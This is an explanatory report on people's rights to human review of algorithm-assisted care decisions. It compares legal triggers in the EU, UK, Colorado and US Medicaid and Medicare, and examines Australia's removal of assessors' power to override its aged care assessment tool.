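# Human review of AI-assisted decisions in care: what a right to request it requires and how it can work in practice

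## AI recommendations in care and what it means to review one

Human review of an AI-assisted decision in care means that a person reconsiders the decision when the individual it affects, or someone acting for them, asks. A decision is AI-assisted when an agency, insurer or care provider uses or follows the output of software to decide how much care someone gets, for how long, or how soon. The software may be a model trained on past cases or a fixed set of written rules. Either kind can produce a result that somebody adopts and the person affected believes is wrong.

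Agencies use such tools partly because human assessors differ from one another and a programme with a limited budget has to divide it among thousands of people on some consistent basis. The US federal government approved a new Arkansas home care programme for frail older people and adults with physical disabilities on the understanding that the state would allocate hours with an objective tool, according to the Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information*. Supporters also expect quicker processing and less fraud. In the Federation of American Scientists' *FairCare Verification* (2026), a memo on Medicaid (the joint federal and state health programme for Americans on low incomes), Y. Tony Yang agrees that these aims matter but objects that proponents often claim the gains without independent validation.

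### The main kinds of tool

Some tools allocate hours of home care, or the money to pay for it. In January 2016, Arkansas began using one called Resource Utilization Groups, or RUGs, which lowered the maximum for most recipients from about eight hours a day to about five, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette article *Wage law pares caregivers pay* (2019). *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) reports that nearly half of recipients suffered dramatic cuts in 2016. The state replaced the tool in 2019.

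Other software predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or in rehabilitation, and an insurer can use the prediction to decide when to stop paying. *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools* (2025) discusses a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth over one such tool, nH Predict.

Insurers also use software when they decide whether to approve a treatment before the patient receives it, a step called prior authorisation. In January 2026 the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) began WISeR, a six-year trial of prior authorisation for selected services in traditional Medicare, the federal insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. CMS announced the trial in *Medicare Program; Implementation of Prior Authorization for Select Services* (2025).

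Risk scores estimate the chance of a future event, and staff decide how to respond. Hospitals use them to flag patients who may fall or deteriorate. The best-known example in child protection is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania. Call screeners there have weighed its score alongside their own judgement since August 2016 when deciding whether to investigate a report of abuse or neglect, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*.

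Monitoring in care homes is the most loosely defined group. AHCA/NCAL (2026), the trade body for American nursing homes and assisted living, told the US health department that many of its members use sensors and remote monitoring for residents' safety, as well as software that supports treatment decisions. Staff make a decision about a resident's care when they respond to a run of bed-sensor alerts by restricting the resident's movements, even though an alert by itself hardly looks like a care decision.

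### Fixed rules and learned models

A rule-based algorithm follows instructions that people wrote in advance. For example, if the assessor records that a person cannot get out of bed alone, the software adds a set number of points. If the total passes a threshold, it assigns a particular level of care. The same answers always give the same result, and someone who has the rules can in principle trace that result back to the line that produced it.

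A learned model gets its weights from past cases. Developers choose an outcome, assemble records of people for whom they know whether it occurred, and use a statistical procedure to find the combination of factors that best predicts it. According to the county's *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2018), the Allegheny tool weighted more than 100 factors for each child using logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event. It then converted the result into scores from 1 to 20.

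The outcome that developers choose to predict matters as much as how they calculate the score. Allegheny's first version predicted both a further report about the child and the child's removal from home. Later versions predicted only removal, because a high score for further reports could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect, as the county noted in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024). Yet the county's public page describes the score as the likelihood that a child will experience harm. Removal is a decision by authorities, who can remove a child who has not been seriously harmed or leave at home one who has. Anyone reviewing a decision that relied on such a score would need to know whether it predicts harm or removal.

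Even fixed rules can be hard to follow. The Arkansas algorithm ran to 16 pages, and the head of the responsible division and senior members of his staff testified that they did not understand it, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*.

The legal meaning of "AI" also doesn't settle which tools deserve scrutiny. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the EU's AI Act does not cover software that only executes rules written by humans, but it does cover expert systems that draw inferences from knowledge humans have encoded. It also does not cover some systems built on long-established methods such as logistic regression. Australia's health department made a similar point when it objected to the word "AI" for its aged care tool and called it a "classification algorithm", as The Medical Republic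 reported in *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*. The department may well be right about the label, but an older person who gets too little help has the same reason to want the result checked, whatever the tool is called.

### The path of a decision

The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) sets out most of the steps for Australia's publicly funded aged care system. First, an assessor gathers data about the older person's health, abilities and circumstances. Software, here the Integrated Assessment Tool, then turns the answers into a recommendation, meaning a score, category, number of hours or end date that nobody has yet adopted. The European Commission observes that a recommendation becomes a decision if an agency applies it automatically.

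In Australia, an official called an assessment delegate is the legal decision-maker and must follow criteria set by the rules, according to emails in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). This step is a sign-off, in which a human approves a decision before it takes effect, whether or not the person affected wants that approval. An agency may require sign-off for only some results. Under WISeR, a clinician must look at every refusal but doesn't have to look at approvals, according to *CMMI ushers in new era with WISeR model* by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright.

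The older person then receives a decision notice with the outcome, the reasons for it and how to challenge it. If she disagrees, she has 28 days to request a review in writing, giving her reasons. Human review begins only after that request. The reviewer is a departmental official of equal or higher rank who took no part in the original decision. The reviewer may affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside and make a new one. The department's documents conflict on who may review, since its *Guide to Aged Care Law* lists the original decision-maker as a possible reviewer. It is hard to see how that person could take a fresh look.

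Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, draw a distinction that helps separate sign-off from review. They compare a required approval to a gate, because the process produces no decision without it. A person who can intervene, but whose inaction lets the process continue, is like a switch. A sign-off is still a gate even if the official approves every case without examining it, so its existence is no evidence that anybody examined the case. Human review is a switch, and it happens only if somebody asks for it.

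According to Baum and Laux, a human outside the main process can change an individual decision only by intervening before it takes effect; later checks improve future decisions. But a person who requests a review wants her own decision changed, and she often asks after her care hours have already been cut. If the agency keeps the old hours in place until the review ends, the reviewer can still prevent the loss. Otherwise, the reviewer can restore the hours from a later date but cannot make up for the help she has already missed.

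The last step is an appeal to an outside body. In Australia this is the Administrative Review Tribunal, which is independent of the department, charges a fee and hears a case only after the internal review. Under WISeR, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), nobody can appeal against a refusal of advance approval until the provider has performed the service and submitted a claim. If the provider will not risk not being paid, the patient cannot appeal, although the provider may resubmit the request.

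### Reassessments and complaints

People, and sometimes agencies, confuse review with reassessment. A reassessment gathers new data because the person's circumstances have changed, and leads to a new decision about what she needs now. A review concerns whether the earlier decision was correct, though the reviewer may consider new evidence on that question. The Australian department does not backdate the result of a reassessment to the original assessment, so a person who accepts one in place of a review may give up any claim for the months between the two assessments. A reviewer who notices a significant change in circumstances may suggest a reassessment instead, but only the older person can withdraw her request for review.

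Even official examples can be unclear about the difference between a review and a reassessment. The *Guide to Aged Care Law* describes Margaret, a 78-year-old with mild cognitive impairment who lives alone and asks for a review because her health has declined and she has had several falls. The reviewer raises her priority from medium to high. If her health declined after the original decision, a reassessment would probably be the right process under the department's manual.

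A complaint concerns how someone behaved or how an organisation handled a case. It may lead to an apology or a better procedure without changing the person's hours of care. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about Australian government agencies, can recommend improvements but does not make a new decision. My Aged Care's *Understanding your rights and how to raise concerns*, an Australian government page, lists an "assessment outcome" among the things people may complain about, and further down offers internal review for the same grievance. Someone who complains first could miss the 28-day deadline for requesting a review. Officials also sometimes treat a review request as a complaint, and the Queensland Law Handbook advises people in Australia's disability insurance scheme on how to prevent this.

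### Why people in care are in a different position

A person in care often depends on the body that made the decision, or on workers it pays, for help with washing and eating that same evening, whereas a loan applicant turned down by a bank's software can usually try another bank. Care home residents are more dependent still, since AHCA/NCAL points out that the facility is home to most of the people in its members' care. People this dependent may be afraid to complain. The Australian department recognises this in its manual, which calls for processes that let older people complain "without fear of reprisal".

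Illness makes it harder to challenge a decision. Liang, Samper-Ternent and colleagues (2025), in *Associations between Caregiver-Provider Communication Quality and Unmet Care Needs Among Older Adults*, studied 1,414 older Americans living in the community with help from relatives or other unpaid carers. About 22% had possible or probable dementia, and on average they had difficulty with six of twelve daily activities. A diagnosis of dementia does not by itself take away the ability to decide, and Australian law presumes that ability for each new decision. But finding the right form, obtaining a doctor's letter and setting out reasons within four weeks takes more than the ability to decide.

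Missing help can also cause harm quickly. Liang and colleagues counted twelve consequences, including going without a hot meal, soiling one's clothes, having to stay in bed and making a medication mistake. Half of their sample reported at least one in the previous year. *The Future Availability of Family Caregivers* (Freedman, Margolis and colleagues, 2026) found such unmet needs in about a fifth of unmarried Americans over 65, against roughly a tenth of married ones. Research cited in *Which unmet social care needs have the biggest impact on healthy ageing?* links unmet need to dehydration, falls, burns, hospital admission and death. Poor health also creates need, so the link probably runs both ways.

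These studies did not measure how soon harm follows a cut, because the surveys asked about a past month or year. But a person misses a meal or spends a night in wet clothes on the day the helper does not come. A review that takes 90 days, the limit in Australia, could be prompt by the standards of public administration and still end after most of the harm has happened.

### An invented case

In an invented case, an 82-year-old woman lives alone and receives 28 hours of home care a week, or four hours a day. When her agency reassesses her, an assessor visits and enters her answers into software, which recommends 18 hours a week, or a little over two and a half hours a day. An official approves the reduction, and she receives a decision notice in the post.

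The woman is fictional, but her 36% loss is realistic. In Arkansas, the fall from eight hours to five was a 37.5% cut. Legal Aid of Arkansas reported that around 100 people came to it in a year, most of whom had received 40 hours or more and had lost between 20% and 60%. People who seek out a lawyer are likely to have had the worst cuts, so these figures do not describe the typical recipient.

Her 18 hours could have several explanations. The assessor may have recorded that she can get out of bed alone when she cannot, in which case a reviewer need only correct the answer and run the software again. The answers may be accurate but the rules may leave out something important, such as nobody else being in the house at night. She would then need an override, meaning that a human uses their own judgement to replace the software's result. Or she may have regained some strength and need less help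 than before, in which case a careful reviewer would leave the 18 hours unchanged. She may not be able to tell from the notice which explanation is true.

Whether a right to human review is of any use to her depends on the answers to these questions:

1. Does a decision like hers carry a right to human review at all, given that an official signed it off?
2. Can the reviewer set a number of hours other than the one the software produces?
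3. What must the agency tell her about the software's part in the decision, and what must it keep on record?
4. How soon must the review finish, and does she keep her 28 hours until then?
5. Is she likely to ask, and who may ask for her if she cannot?
6. What protects her, her relatives and any care worker who takes her side from worse treatment afterwards?
7. How likely is the reviewer to rubber-stamp the 18 hours, approving them without examining her case?
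8. How can the agency set up the review so that a reviewer who disagrees with the software is able to act on it?
9. If the fault lies in the software's rules, what does her review do for everyone else whose hours fell for the same reason?

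## Which decisions carry a right to human review

The 82-year-old woman in the invented case wants someone to review the cut in her care from 28 hours a week to 18. Whether she has a right to a review depends on the trigger, the condition a decision must meet before that right arises. European data protection law gives the right when no human took a meaningful part in the decision. Colorado gives it when software materially influenced the result. The EU's AI Act attaches its duties to a list of high-risk uses. American public health insurance gives a right to review for any adverse decision, however the agency or insurer reached it.

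These conditions are very different. If the official who approved her 18 hours is a nurse who signs every recommendation within seconds, without opening the assessor's notes, the agency can still truthfully write in the decision notice that a qualified professional approved the reduction.

### Decisions with no meaningful human part

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts solely automated decisions, which software makes without meaningful human involvement. It covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, which would include a cut in publicly funded care. An organisation may make such a decision only if a contract makes it necessary, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it. In the contract and consent cases, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome.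 Where a law authorises the decision, Article 22 leaves the safeguards to that law. A public agency would normally rely on a law, so the woman's claim to a human reviewer would depend on the safeguards her national parliament included.

The UK kept the GDPR after it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. An organisation that takes a significant decision by software alone must tell the person about it, let them make representations, provide human intervention if they want it and allow them to contest the result. But the old restrictions largely survive for health data, so the rules have loosened less for care than for, say, lending.

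Draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, explains what counts as meaningful human involvement in automated decision-making (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). A person must assess every decision while it can still be changed, have the authority to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take account of the data behind the result. Spot checks are not enough because they leave some people's decisions unchecked. Entering data for the software to process does not count either, so the assessor's visit to the woman's home would not help the agency.

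The nurse fails this test because she has not considered the data, even though she may have the authority to change 18 back to 28. The woman therefore keeps her legal right despite the nurse's signature, but she will find it hard to prove. Her notice mentions a nurse, and she cannot know how long the nurse looked at the case. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human took part, but the agency writes that record and also makes the first judgement on whether its own process is solely automated.

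Organisations seem to be poor judges of whether their decisions are solely automated. The ICO spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and found that many of those using automated recruitment were probably making solely automated decisions without realising it, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) also mentions evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. Recruitment is not care, and 30 employers is a small group, but a care agency has the same reasons to believe that a signature counts as meaningful human involvement.

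A right to review that exists only when no human took part in the decision gives an organisation a reason to add a human, and the easiest way is to have someone sign the decision. This incentive is stronger in care than in most fields, because a solely automated decision that uses health data is unlawful in the UK unless the person explicitly consented, or a contract or a law supports the decision and there is a substantial public interest in using the data. An agency that admits its nurse signed without really considering the decision may therefore be admitting that the decision was illegal, which is worse than admitting that it forgot to offer a review. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 state that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, but someone still has to discover the fabrication.

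The trigger has the odd result that if the nurse spends half an hour on the file and still gets it wrong, the woman has no right to review under these provisions. Although a defender of the law could answer that a human has already considered her case, the woman had no chance to tell the nurse that she cannot get out of bed alone. A second reader could also catch mistakes, whether the nurse or the software made them.

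According to the ICO, a system that merely applies a rule a human has already set does not take a decision of its own. Its example is a business whose system accepts some payment cards and rejects others. An agency that uses a points table could therefore argue that whoever wrote the table decided the woman's hours. But the ICO also gives an example of a system that does take decisions, a social security system that profiles claimants to evaluate whether they qualify and how much to pay them. A care assessment evaluates a person's health in much the same way, so a system that uses a points table for care probably takes decisions too. If the payment card example applied instead, the woman would lose the right to review because the software was simple.

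### Scores that others rely on

In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU considered another way of avoiding Article 22, in case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a lender a score for a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the borrower's legal protection, because the lender could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would owe her nothing under Article 22.

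Suppose that a separate company scores the woman in the invented case and the care agency adopts its score almost every time. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the company would already have taken the decision when it produced the score, so the nurse's later signature would not matter. This improves the woman's position on paper, but the duty to provide human review would fall on the company, whose staff can correct a score but cannot award hours of care.

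The ruling also concerned two independent organisations. If the agency runs the tool itself and its own nurse signs the result, it isn't clear that the same reasoning applies, and the woman would again have to argue about how carefully the nurse checked the result. UK courts may take account of the ruling but need not follow it, because the Court gave it after the UK had left the EU.

### Decisions that software influenced

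The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) lets a person request human review after an adverse outcome, including a material reduction in a service, if software "materially influenced" the decision. The software's output must have been more than a trivial factor and must have affected the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. The act's definition of the technology is not limited to machine-learning models, so a points table that recommends hours of care should count. However, the act excludes calculators and certain spreadsheets, and an organisation with a simple tool might claim that it is exempt.

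The signature makes no difference to the woman's case, because the software recommended 18 hours and she received 18. It may even help her, since a nurse who agrees every time is good evidence that the software determines the outcome. To avoid this trigger, an organisation would have to reduce its software's influence on decisions, which is a much better incentive than the one Article 22 creates. Under the act, she could also demand a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers the available primary evidence and does not default to the system's output.

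Unfortunately, the act's exemptions take most of this away in care. The act exempts organisations covered by HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, from many of its duties except in employment decisions, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). Instead, they must give patients a general notice about their use of advanced technologies, with further disclosures in some cases. HIPAA covers health insurers, Medicare and Medicaid, as well as nursing homes and home care agencies that bill electronically. The exemption therefore seems to cover the agency that would have cut the woman's hours. An assisted living company that accepts only private payment might fall outside HIPAA, and its residents would then keep the right.

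The new act also makes an exception for insurers. It treats those subject to Colorado's existing rules on algorithmic discrimination as compliant (Mondaq, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). The existing rules forbid insurers to use outside consumer data and predictive models in ways that discriminate unfairly by race, sex, disability and similar characteristics, according to Holland & Knight's *State AI Health Tracker* (2026). An insurer could follow these rules and still wrongly refuse someone's care, and a ban on discrimination doesn't give that person a right to human review.

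Where the right applies, the organisation must provide review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase that is not in the act's list of definitions. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, the privacy group EPIC objects that many of the organisations likely to use such software are exempt and that individuals cannot sue organisations that violate their rights. Only the state attorney general can enforce the act.

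Its timetable is also somewhat uncertain. The governor signed the act on 14 May 2026, and its main duties begin on 1 January 2027, according to the legislature's summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The act replaces a 2024 law that never took effect. The Colorado Attorney General proposed rules on 11 August and invited comments until at least 26 October, according to the office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the start date.

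Enforcement may be delayed. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the 2024 law, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce that law or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026). xAI has 28 days after the formal rulemaking to file the request. Many of its claims are moot, according to the National Law Review, because the new act dropped the duties on algorithmic discrimination that xAI had mainly challenged. The delay may therefore be short, but until it ends nobody can make an organisation in Colorado provide the review.

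### Uses on a high-risk list

The EU's AI Act relies on a list of uses. The list includes systems that public authorities, or others acting for them, use to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce or withdraw them. The woman's cut fits that description well if the tool counts as AI. Software that only executes human-written rules does not count.

Article 14 of the Act obliges developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and disregard or override their output. Article 26 obliges the organisation using the system to assign that oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Both duties apply whether or not anyone requests a review, and neither entitles the woman to have her own case reopened.

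Article 86 entitles her only to an explanation. The organisation must tell her what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. She has this right even though the nurse signed the decision, because Article 86 covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of a system's output, whether or not a human is involved. (The GDPR's right to an explanation of the logic involved, which the Court of Justice interpreted in Dun & Bradstreet Austria in 2025, is tied to automated decisions.) A good explanation might show her that the assessor had recorded her mobility wrongly, but she would still need some other law to get her hours back.

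The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* also delays Articles 14 and 26, to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and keeping the original date of August 2026 would have raised costs too much.

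Article 86 is not among the postponed sections so, read literally, it has applied since 2 August 2026. But the provisions that classify a system as high-risk have been postponed. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on a right concerning high-risk systems before the rules that define them apply, and the dates in Article 113 do not settle this.

### Any adverse decision

US federal law requires every state Medicaid programme to offer a hearing to people whose claims it denies or fails to act on promptly. Federal regulations extend this right to people whose services the state ends, suspends or reduces. An impartial official who had no direct part in the original decision conducts the hearing. People whose Medicaid cover is run by a private insurer under contract normally appeal to the insurer before requesting a state hearing.

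For the woman, this is by far the easiest trigger to meet. She only has to show that the agency reduced her hours, which the notice proves. She does not need to know that software was involved, whether it counts as AI or how long the nurse looked at its result. She would have the same right if a careful nurse had made the decision without software.

Medicare has a similar trigger. People in traditional Medicare can appeal a refusal to pay, first to the contractor that processed the claim and eventually, if the sum is large enough, to a federal court. Members of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative, first ask their insurer to reconsider. If the insurer upholds its refusal to cover care, it must send the case to an independent reviewer. A patient whose insurer stops paying for a nursing home stay based on a predicted discharge date can use a separate fast appeal.

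The right is broad but has gaps. A state does not have to hold a Medicaid hearing if the only issue is a federal or state law that requires an automatic change for some or all recipients. If the state lowered the hours for everyone in the woman's category, it could argue that she was disputing only the law itself. She could still argue that the software had put her in the wrong category. The WISeR trial leaves another gap, because a patient who never receives the treatment has no refused claim to appeal.

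A trigger that applies whether or not software was used also does nothing to disclose its use. The woman could go through an entire hearing without learning that a tool had set her hours, and so have no reason to ask the official to examine it. Arkansas Medicaid recipients already had the right to a hearing when the state's algorithm cut their care in 2016. That right did not prevent the cuts, although a right to review can hardly do that by itself.

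### Laws that require a clinician's decision

Many American laws that people describe as guaranteeing human review only require a clinician to sign off before an insurer refuses care. They give the patient no new way to reopen the decision.

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, is the best-known example. It allows a health insurer to deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity only if a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional makes the decision. That person must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances. The law covers algorithms and other software tools as well as AI, so it applies whether or not software that follows fixed rules counts as AI.

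According to Holland & Knight's tracker, updated in May 2026, newer laws in Nebraska and Washington forbid insurers to rely "solely" on AI when they deny or delay care. This wording has the same weakness as Article 22, because in the nurse's case the insurer can argue that it relied on both the software and the nurse. Both states also require a qualified clinician to make the refusal, but a clinician can also sign quickly, without a careful review.

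Arizona and Utah regulate how the clinician reasons. An Arizona insurer's medical director must review each denial of prior authorisation individually and may not rely solely on a recommendation from any other source. Utah's law, effective in January 2027, requires independent medical judgement. Signing a denial within seconds would breach both laws if someone could show that the reviewer had barely considered it. Texas goes further and bars insurers' reviewers from using automated systems to make a refusal "in whole or in part", while allowing them for administrative support and fraud detection. Read literally, the Texas law would prohibit the decision in the woman's case if an insurer had made it, even with a reviewer's signature, because the software had already supplied the figure of 18 hours.

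Some states required clinicians to evaluate refusals of care before AI became a concern. Missouri has done so since 1997, according to Holland & Knight, and Ohio's 1998 law requires a clinician in the relevant specialty when a patient appeals. Some states regulate only refusals. Illinois, for example, lets an accredited automated process certify that care is necessary but reserves refusals for clinicians. This seems sensible, as few patients want protection from a quick approval. However, an insurer could present the woman's 18 hours as an approval when it is also a refusal of ten more. Laws that cover decisions to "modify" care, as California's and Nebraska's do, handle such cases better than laws that mention only denials.

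Since 2024, federal regulations have also required Medicare Advantage insurers to base decisions on medical necessity on the patient's own history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. A reviewer cannot meet this requirement without reading the notes. CMS told insurers the same year that they may use an algorithm to help predict how long a patient will need care but may not end cover on the prediction alone.

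None of these rules lets a patient start a review herself, but they can help her if she has another right to one. For example, a Medicare Advantage member who appeals can argue that the insurer ignored her clinical notes. The independent reviewer can then consider whether the insurer broke the rules, as well as settle the medical disagreement.

### Care homes, insurers and public agencies

Care home residents have the weakest position, although they depend most on the organisation that makes the decisions. In Europe, the GDPR applies to care homes as it does to any organisation that handles personal data. But staff usually respond to an alert before anything happens to the resident, and their response may count as meaningful human involvement. The AI Act's list of benefit decisions covers public authorities and those acting for them, which leaves out most of a private home's day-to-day decisions.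 In the United States, a nursing home resident can demand a state hearing about a transfer or discharge. If staff restrict his movements after a run of bed-sensor alerts, he can raise it when they plan his care or file a grievance, but the home may apologise and still keep the restriction in place.

Insurers in the United States face more overlapping duties. Besides Medicare and Medicaid appeals, federal law gives members of most private health plans an internal appeal and then an outside review. The state laws on clinicians' decisions also apply to insurers, but federal law generally prevents states from applying them to Medicare Advantage or to employers that fund their own health plans. In the EU, the high-risk list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance but does not mention refused claims, so a patient whose claim is refused would rely on the GDPR or insurance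 law.

A right to review is easiest to enforce against public agencies, mainly because of ordinary administrative law, which is not specific to AI. Examples include Medicaid hearings and Australia's internal review of aged care decisions. AI-specific laws would add a right to an explanation in the EU, but probably very little in Colorado because of the HIPAA exemption.

### The case for a narrow trigger

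Businesses and some governments want the right to review to cover fewer decisions because review takes money and time. The US Chamber of Commerce made part of this case to Colorado's attorney general in October 2026, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026). It complained, fairly, that the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs, and it asked that no duty begin until at least twelve months after the final rules. It also argued that a draft presumption about when software materially influences a decision went beyond the statute and should be narrowed. That objection is open to doubt because the Colorado General Assembly's bill, as introduced, expressly allowed the attorney general to clarify material influence through presumptions.

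In care, the more serious argument for a narrow trigger is delay. An agency has a limited number of reviewers, and if the right covers every adverse decision, they will receive many that were correct. People whose care hours are wrong will then wait longer for a review. A narrow trigger reserves reviewers for cases that no human has examined, which probably contain the most undetected errors.

The narrow trigger saves less staff time when an agency meaningfully involves a person in each decision. If an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year and a nurse spends 20 minutes examining each, which is roughly what meaningful involvement might take, it needs about 3,300 hours of nursing time, or two full-time posts. If it instead offered review to everyone and each review took five hours, it would need the same time only if about 670 people, or nearly 7%, asked for one. A nurse who signed each recommendation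 in ten seconds would need only 28 hours a year. These figures are invented, and many agencies would want both the examination and the review, but they suggest that the narrow trigger saves time mainly for organisations that treat the signature as a formality.

The any-decision trigger therefore suits care best. Under it, the woman does not have to prove anything she cannot see, and Medicaid has used it for decades in very large programmes. Sorting urgent requests from the rest and employing enough reviewers is a better response to concerns about delay than making her right depend on how long a nurse looked at a screen.

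### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Trigger | What the person may demand | From whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 (EU) | Significant decision with no meaningful human part | Human intervention and a chance to contest; where a law authorises the decision, the safeguards in that law | Any organisation that takes the decision, including the maker of a score on which others draw strongly |
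| UK GDPR Articles 22A to 22D | Significant decision with no meaningful human part | Information, human intervention and a chance to contest | Any organisation that takes the decision |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Significant adverse decision based on a listed high-risk system | An explanation, but no review | The organisation using the system; in care, mostly public agencies |
| Colorado SB 26-189, from January 2027 | Adverse outcome that software materially influenced | Help with correcting data; human review where commercially reasonable | Organisations outside the HIPAA and insurer exemptions |
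| Medicaid hearing (US) | Denial, reduction, suspension or ending of services | A hearing before an impartial official | The state, often after an appeal to the insurer |
| Medicare appeal (US) | Refusal to cover or pay for care | Reconsideration, then outside review | The Medicare contractor or Medicare Advantage insurer |
| SB 1120 and similar state laws | None; the duty applies without a request | No new review; a clinician must make the refusal | Health insurers under state regulation |
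| Medicare Advantage rule on individual circumstances | None; the duty applies without a request | No new review, but a ground to argue on appeal | Medicare Advantage insurers |

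## Whether the reviewer can change the result: Australia's aged care assessment tool

A reviewer who agrees that a decision is wrong may still lack the power to correct it. If the reviewer can only correct the data and run the software again, the software still determines the new number of hours. Running a rule-based tool again with the same answers gives the same result, so the woman in the invented case would get 18 hours every time.

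A reviewer may instead set the decision aside and send the case back to the agency. This helps if the first official skipped a step, but an official who has to follow the software will give the woman the same 18 hours.

An override goes further, because the reviewer can accept every answer in the file and still set a different number.

Australia's aged care system allows corrections, but it doesn't let assessors override the assessment tool's result for ongoing care at home. Within a year of the system's launch, this ban had led to an Ombudsman's investigation, a Senate inquiry and a bill to let assessors override results.

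### How the tool sets a funding level

Since 1 November 2025, Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool has assigned one of eight funding levels to each person who qualifies for ongoing care under the Support at Home programme. An assessor visits or phones the older person and enters the answers, using any of 11 clinically validated tests where needed. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*.

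The national audit office's *Aged care single assessment system* calls the algorithm "rules-based", which is true in that the same answers always lead to the same level. But internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe three layers. The first covers what the person can do for herself, the second how well she is already getting the help she needs, and the third "compounding factors" that make her situation more complex than that of someone with similar abilities and support. The aged care rules set out the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations, whose weights normally come from data.

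### How the override disappeared

The department collected data from 22,002 assessments in a three-month trial that began in April 2023. It then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system on. In their report, which is among the released papers, the consultants said they understood that further testing would settle how far a human kept the final say over funding, and they called this an important limitation of their opinion. They did not examine whether the system would work well enough to do without a human decision-maker. They also thought it prudent to run such a system for a period before letting it determine anyone's funding.

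According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to the 2024-25 budget, about a year and a half before the launch.

Assessors seem to have found out much later. *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* (Liao) reports that early departmental guidance had promised them an override. In mid-October 2025, officials were still emailing one another "dot points on override". The department planned to send out a new edition of the assessment manual on 31 October, the day before the launch, to "clarify" when assessors could override the tool. HelloCare (2026) reported that Lynda Henderson, an aged care consultant in the working group that helped design the system, called it a fundamental betrayal of the group's intentions.

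The department expected to be asked how anyone could know the algorithm was right if assessors could no longer exercise clinical judgement. The suggested answer in its talking points for the launch was that assessors use their judgement when they complete the tool, and that the department would monitor the results.

### What assessors and reviewers may still change

Assessors can still override the tool to recommend residential care and certain short-term programmes, such as restorative or end-of-life care. They cannot move someone from level 3 of home support to level 4. So although the programme is meant to support people at home, an assessor who thinks a level is too low for someone to live safely at home can override the tool to recommend a nursing home, but not more help at home.

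The override button remains in the software. If an assessor uses it, the system prompts them for a reason. The department told assessment organisations that it would monitor overrides and raise improper ones with them as part of managing their contracts, though it promised to be "supportive and educational" at first. If someone finds an error in an assessment, the official who made the decision can request a correction within 42 days.

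The department says rule 81-10 of the aged care rules is so prescriptive that officials cannot approve any level except the tool's. Senator Paul Scarr, who sits on the committee that examines such rules, disagreed in March 2026. In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) pointed out that rule 81-10 doesn't mention overrides. He found the ban on page 37 of a user guide, and said nobody had suggested to his committee that overrides would be banned.

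Both sides may be reading the rule correctly. A rule that puts everyone who meets certain criteria at level 5 excludes level 6, even if it doesn't use the word "override". However, the department's argument is weaker because the rules omit the regression equations and so don't contain the whole test. The Commonwealth Ombudsman has since accepted that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions.

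Under the UK regulator's test, human involvement is meaningful only if the person has the authority to change the decision. In Australia, neither the assessor nor the official who approves the level of ongoing home care has that authority, so neither meets the test.

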